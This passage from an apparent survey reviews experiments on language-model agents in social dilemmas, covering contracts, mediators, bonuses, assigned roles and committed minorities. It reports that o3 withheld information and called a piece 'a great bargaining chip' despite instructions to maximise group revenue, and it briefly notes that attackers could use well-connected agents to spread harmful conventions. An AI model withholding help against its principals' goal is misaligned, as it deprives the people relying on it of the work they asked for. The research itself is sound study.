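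Ilami and Heydari checked for imitation directly, by comparing how agents responded to those they could observe and to those they couldn't. In every game except the crowded bar, agents moved towards the recent actions of the agents they could observe, and more strongly than towards those of the agents they couldn't. In the bar game, they moved away from the actions of observed agents, but even more strongly from those of unobserved agents, probably because the summary gave everyone the total attendance. It is therefore less clear how the links did harm in that game.

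Welfare rarely rose or fell steadily as links were added. In the threshold game, it dropped to 3,057 at 40 links, recovered to 3,572 at 70 and then fell to its lowest level at 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that observation spreads free-riding but also helps the group pass the threshold together. Results varied so much between runs in the middle of this range that the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

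In the bar game, welfare would have been about 820 if six agents had gone every time, and about 128 if all had stayed at home. With 90 links, the agents did slightly worse than if they had all stayed at home. A planner that could send private recommendations, as in Aumann's game, could tell six agents to go and four to stay. Observation links don't give identical agents a way to divide the roles like this.

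### Who observes whom

Ilami and Heydari then fixed the number of links at 40 and changed only their arrangement. In the hub network, a few agents have many links, while in the regular network every agent has the same number. The expander mixes the whole group well. The barbell is two tightly linked communities joined by a bridge, so behaviour spreads quickly within each community and slowly between them.

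| Game | Hub | Regular | Expander | Barbell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 8,870 | 8,761 | 8,032 | 6,189 |
| Threshold public goods | 3,567 | 3,135 | 3,425 | 3,110 |
| Crowded bar | 163 | 124 | 151 | 110 |

The network's shape made a significant difference in all three misaligned games. The barbell had the lowest average welfare each time, between 13% and 33% below the hub, but it was clearly worse than every other network only in the public goods game. In the threshold game, it was practically tied with the regular network. In the aligned games, shape made no significant difference except in the exploration game, where it changed welfare by less than 2%.

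Ilami and Heydari think free-riding becomes entrenched within each half of the barbell because agents there mostly see others in the same half. The four networks differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't establish which feature is responsible.

They contrast this with evolutionary models, where clusters can protect cooperation. Agents in those models copy successful neighbours, whereas these agents followed the behaviour they saw without knowing what it had earned. Cooperators in a cluster on a grid also benefit mainly each other, but in this public goods game all ten agents share the pool equally, so a cluster of contributors can't keep the benefits to itself. The barbell's poor performance is therefore not evidence against clusters where agents interact only with their neighbours.

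The timing of observation had less effect. Delaying most observation until late in the bar game seemed to hurt the agents, but no difference between early and late observation remained significant after Ilami and Heydari corrected for multiple comparisons.

All of these results come from one small model, Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters. Using identical copies let the researchers attribute differences to the links, but it also made the harm in the public goods game depend on how this model behaves. Observation could not reduce contributions from a model that free-rode from the start, and a model that tended to reward contributors might do better when it could see who they were. The researchers also adjusted the games in pilot runs until information could change welfare, so the effects may be smaller in games without this tuning. They acknowledge that even a limited repetition with a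 second model would help establish how general the pattern is.

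## Groups of language-model agents under contracts, mediators and bonuses

A learner responds to a planner's payments because training changes its behaviour until it earns more. Agents built on language models usually receive no training in the game. They read the rules and payoffs as text and write a choice, so a payment influences them only if they take it into account.

### Four games and four mechanisms

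Tewolde and colleagues designed CoopEval to test this with six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons before answering. The instructions told each agent to maximise its own points. Actions had neutral labels such as "A0", which made it harder for a model to recognise a famous game and recite the usual answer. The researchers ran every possible match-up three times in four social dilemmas:

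- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.
- In the Public Goods game, three agents each decide whether to contribute 1. Each contribution becomes 1.5, which all three share equally, so a contributor gets back only 0.5.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each gets that number. Otherwise the agent with the lower number gets 2 more than it, and the other gets 2 less than it.
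- In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the investor invests and the partner shares. A partner who keeps everything gets 20 and leaves the investor with 0.

The researchers then added one of four mechanisms. Under repetition, the same agents kept playing each other, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but each agent saw what its new partner had recently done. Under mediation, an agent could let a mediator choose its action. Under contracts, agents could agree to pay each other depending on their actions.

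The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, all of them voted, and the proposal with the most approvals went forward. The planner only provided the option to use a mediator or contract and enforced it.

### A mediator and a contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The table shows one agent's payoff for each of its options.

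| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner also delegates. This requires the mediator to defect for a lone delegator. If it cooperated instead, the partner could stay out, defect and get 3. Even with this rule, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner defects gets 1 whether it delegates or defects.

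A contract in CoopEval sets a payment for each action, on the same terms for every agent. Suppose that anyone who defects has to pay the other agent 2:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now strictly dominant. Like any transfer between agents, the contract leaves the total payoff in each cell unchanged, and neither agent pays anything if both cooperate.

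The contract takes effect only if every agent signs it; otherwise, they play the original game. An outside planner, by contrast, can promise payments without the agents' consent. Refusing and then defecting therefore remains an equilibrium, since one agent's signature has no effect if the other refuses.

### What the mechanisms achieved

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games but contributed only about a fifth of the time in the Public Goods game.

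The next table shows the average payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff if all agents defect and 100% is the payoff if all cooperate.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
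| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts have the highest average, but nearly all of their lead over mediation comes from the Public Goods game. In that game, some mediators cooperate only if all three agents delegate, and GPT-4o and Qwen often did not. All the agents usually signed the winning contract, and 94% of the contracts proposed for this game made contributing at least weakly dominant.

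Good contracts were harder to write in the Trust Game. The partner gains 10 by keeping everything, so the contract has to charge the partner at least 10 for doing so. Claude's proposals made cooperation stable 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models. Repeating the game, which requires no contract, worked better here. The investor has fear but no greed, so a planner could also have targeted the partner alone.

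The low scores for reputation are surprising, because in theory all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation in these games. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. Also showing agents the records of their partner's earlier partners made the results worse, although an agent needs those records to tell whether a past defection was exploitation or a justified punishment.

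The agents also did worse when the game was likely to last longer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simpler records, they achieved an average of 54% of the possible gain when the chance of another round was 70%, but only 32% when it was 90%. A longer expected future should have encouraged cooperation, because an agent with a bad record has more to lose. A planner therefore can't assume that publishing agents' records will make them cooperate, even if a cooperative equilibrium exists.

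Tewolde and colleagues also ran a Stag Hunt, in which the agents only need to coordinate. Average payoffs were 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and between 4.7 and 5.0 with each of the other mechanisms. Contracts helped least here, although they were the best mechanism on average in the dilemmas. GPT-4o and Qwen gained little from them, perhaps because a contract added unnecessary complexity to the game.

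### Selection for higher payoffs

People who can choose between models will tend to pick those that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and increasing the shares of the more successful ones over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the average fell from 7% to 2% of the possible gain, as the agents that still cooperated lost share to those that exploited them. The average rose from 59% to 99% under repetition and reached 100% under mediation and contracts. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation.

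Selection changed only the mix of models. In the Public Goods game under contracts, for example, GPT-4o, Qwen and the reasoning version of Gemini eventually lost out to the other three models. The figures near 100% therefore describe the surviving agents. A planner that has to work with whatever agents are present should expect results closer to the first set of averages.

The gains behind those averages were also uneven. In the Public Goods game under contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 each agent gets if nobody contributes, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. These figures varied widely between runs, but they show that requiring consent doesn't protect an agent that signs a bad contract. Contracts cost the planner nothing in these experiments because enforcement was free and all the money came from other agents.

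### Help that costs the helper nothing

CoopEval instructed its agents to act in their own interest. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) instead told agents to maximise the group's total revenue, in a setting where they lost nothing by helping each other.

Ten copies of one model worked together for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always had two tasks that each required four pieces. A completed task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it. Agents could see who held each piece and could make and answer any number of requests. An agent that shared a piece kept a copy, so sharing did not change its own revenue. A program that requested, shared and submitted everything promptly completed about 204 tasks.

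To learn why models fell short of this, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. The agents mainly had to decide what to share when requests were automated, and only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks when sharing was automated. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the program's total.

| | Nothing automated | Automated requests | Automated sharing |
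|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The models failed in different ways. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5-mini did the work almost perfectly when they could rely on receiving information, but shared too little themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared well but was poor at requesting and submitting. GPT-4.1-mini did badly at both.

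Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini as a model that fails to cooperate, but the evidence is weaker. When nothing was automated, it truthfully answered about 95% of requests and completed half of the possible tasks. Its output collapsed only when the system made the requests, so the automated requests may have caused part of the problem.

The agents also wrote private notes before acting. 39% of o3's notes contained phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The researchers found these phrases by searching for keywords, and a model's notes may not reveal what determined its choice. But o3's notes fit its results, and it seems to have treated a free exchange as a negotiation.

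### Instructions, a bonus and hidden revenues

Yadav and colleagues then tested three changes separately, applying each to all ten agents. The first added explicit instructions to request every piece needed, send whatever others asked for and submit tasks immediately. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. The third hid the other agents' revenues from each agent. The table gives the average number of completed tasks over five runs.

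| | No change | Explicit instructions | $1,000 bonus | Hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

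The bonus nearly tripled o3's output. Yadav and colleagues conclude that small incentives help models that withhold information, while explicit instructions help those that struggle with the work. The results only partly support this, because GPT-5-mini also withheld information but gained more from instructions, which cost nothing, than from the bonus. The bonus worked better than instructions only for o3.

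In theory, any bonus above zero should be enough to make an agent that maximizes only its own revenue share, since sharing doesn't reduce that revenue. But the bonus raised the proportion of requests that o3 answered from 60% to only 69%, and o3 still completed only about half of the possible tasks.

The bonus may also cost the planner more than its size suggests. A task that requires four pieces from other agents generates $4,000 in bonuses, or 40% of its value. Repeated deliveries earned nothing, so if each piece starts with one holder, it can earn at most nine bonuses, and the total can't exceed $900,000. The 66 extra tasks that o3 completed were worth about $656,000. The totals in the table leave out the bonuses, so they don't show whether the extra work was worth what the planner paid.

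Hiding revenues had the least consistent effect. It doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, though only from 12 tasks to 25, and was the most effective change for o3-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse, but its results varied so much that this could be chance. The researchers suggest that seeing others' revenues makes some models competitive. But they also removed public system messages and the agents' own earlier notes, so the effect may have come from one of those.

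They didn't test a targeted bonus, but it would probably achieve little in this game. If the pieces start evenly divided and only one agent shares, another agent can use its own ten pieces and the sharing agent's ten. Only about one task in 800 can be completed with those twenty pieces alone. The sharing agent could pass on more only if someone first shared with it.

### When an assigned role outweighs the payoffs

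Designers often give each agent a role, such as regulator or customer, and describe its motives. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tests what happens when an agent's role and its payoffs favor different actions.

Their four agents were an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, who each made one choice simultaneously. The industrialist could pollute or produce cleanly, the government could regulate or not, the activist could campaign or not, and the citizen could buy cheap or green products. In 41 scenarios, all four choosing the green option was an equilibrium. In the other 12, all four choosing the opposite was an equilibrium, for example because a trade embargo had made clean production impossible. The researchers varied whether agents received a description of their role's motives and whether they saw the full payoff table.

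With role descriptions, the agents almost never reached the polluting equilibrium in those 12 scenarios, even when they could see every payoff. When they saw the payoffs without role descriptions, Qwen2.5-7B reached it in 65% of runs and Qwen2.5-32B in 90%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did not reach it under any condition.

This measure requires all four agents to choose the equilibrium action, so a score of zero doesn't mean that every agent ignored its payoffs. The score would also be zero if the activist always campaigned and the other three always followed their payoffs.

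A high score does not prove that the agents were responding to their payoffs. In the 41 green scenarios, Qwen2.5-32B reached an equilibrium in 96% of runs when it had neither role descriptions nor payoffs, but in only 17% when it could see the payoffs. The agents may have had trouble coordinating, or seeing any numbers at all may have pushed them towards the selfish-sounding options. Such a push could also account for some of the 90% score in the polluting scenarios.

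The results still matter for a planner that uses rewards to change behaviour. Agents with strong roles may do what the planner wants without payment, which makes a subsidy wasteful, or may stick to their roles whatever the planner offers. A planner should therefore run a trial to see whether changing the payoffs changes the agents' choices, instead of relying on calculating their best replies.

Rewriting an agent's role may be a cheaper way to influence it, but the effect is hard to predict. When Manoranjan and Gaikwad tried seven wordings of the roles with the same payoffs, they got an average of more than two different outcomes per scenario.

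CoopEval's agents responded much more to payoffs, but they had neutral action labels and explicit instructions to maximise their points, and most ran on far more capable models. The payoff table in the environmental game also contained 64 numbers, which may have been too many for models of this size. The two studies are compatible if payoffs guide agents mainly when the instructions make payoffs the goal and the model can work out what the payoffs imply.

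### A committed minority

A planner that controls a few agents can try to change how the others behave without altering anyone's payoffs. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this targeted intervention on groups of 24 agents, or 48 for one model.

Agents repeatedly met in random pairs. Each agent chose one of two letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last few interactions, and their instructions didn't mention a larger group. Groups that started without any history settled on a common letter by themselves.

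The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. If there were enough of these committed agents, all the other agents switched to their letter. Otherwise, the group ended up in a mixed state.

The share of committed agents needed to make a group abandon its letter depended on the model and on the letter. It ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B, or one agent in 48, to 67% with Llama-2-70B. With Llama-3.1-70B, groups abandoned one of the letters even without committed agents. A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of 25%.

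These differences reflect collective preferences that are hard to detect in advance. A model could choose both letters equally often on its first turn but favour one once it had a history of matches and mismatches. Groups gave up the favoured letter less easily than the other.

A committed minority can succeed even though an agent that knew everyone's choices would switch only after more than half had switched. Suppose each agent copies the letter that most of its last five partners chose. If a quarter of the group is committed, about 10% of the others will have met mostly the new letter. They switch and expose others to it, until everyone has switched. If only 15% are committed, the process stalls with the new letter at about 20% of all choices. The real agents followed less regular rules, so their thresholds differed.

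### Why a convention is easier to change than a social dilemma

The letter game is about a convention, a choice that agents make because others make it. The group does equally well whichever letter everyone uses, so switching from one to the other doesn't raise welfare, whereas moving from defection to cooperation in a social dilemma does. Mismatches during the switch lower welfare.

In the letter game, an agent that has switched also does best to keep using the new letter once the others use it. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent surrounded by committed cooperators would do best to exploit them, so the letter experiments are not evidence that a few committed cooperators could end a dilemma with greed. The experiments are more relevant to the Stag Hunt, where an agent does best to cooperate if the others do, although the researchers didn't test that game.

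A planner using bonuses would need to offer agents more than 150 points per interaction to make the new letter dominant, because matching earns 150 points more than not matching. It could normally stop offering the bonus once the group had switched, unless the new letter is one that the model's groups abandon without outside pressure.

Thresholds measured in small groups are only a rough guide to those in larger groups. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the required share approached a mathematical model's prediction as groups grew from 100 to 10,000 agents.

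Which agents are committed can matter as much as how many are. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on networks, using response probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four language models. On a network with hubs, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents were the best connected, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were the least connected. An attacker could exploit the influence of well-connected agents to replace a useful convention with a harmful one.

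Targeting the hubs was much less reliable in the simulations by Cimpeanu and colleagues, where defectors could profit by exploiting the cooperators next to them. Agents in the letter game can't profit from holding out in this way, so the hubs' choice can spread to the whole network.
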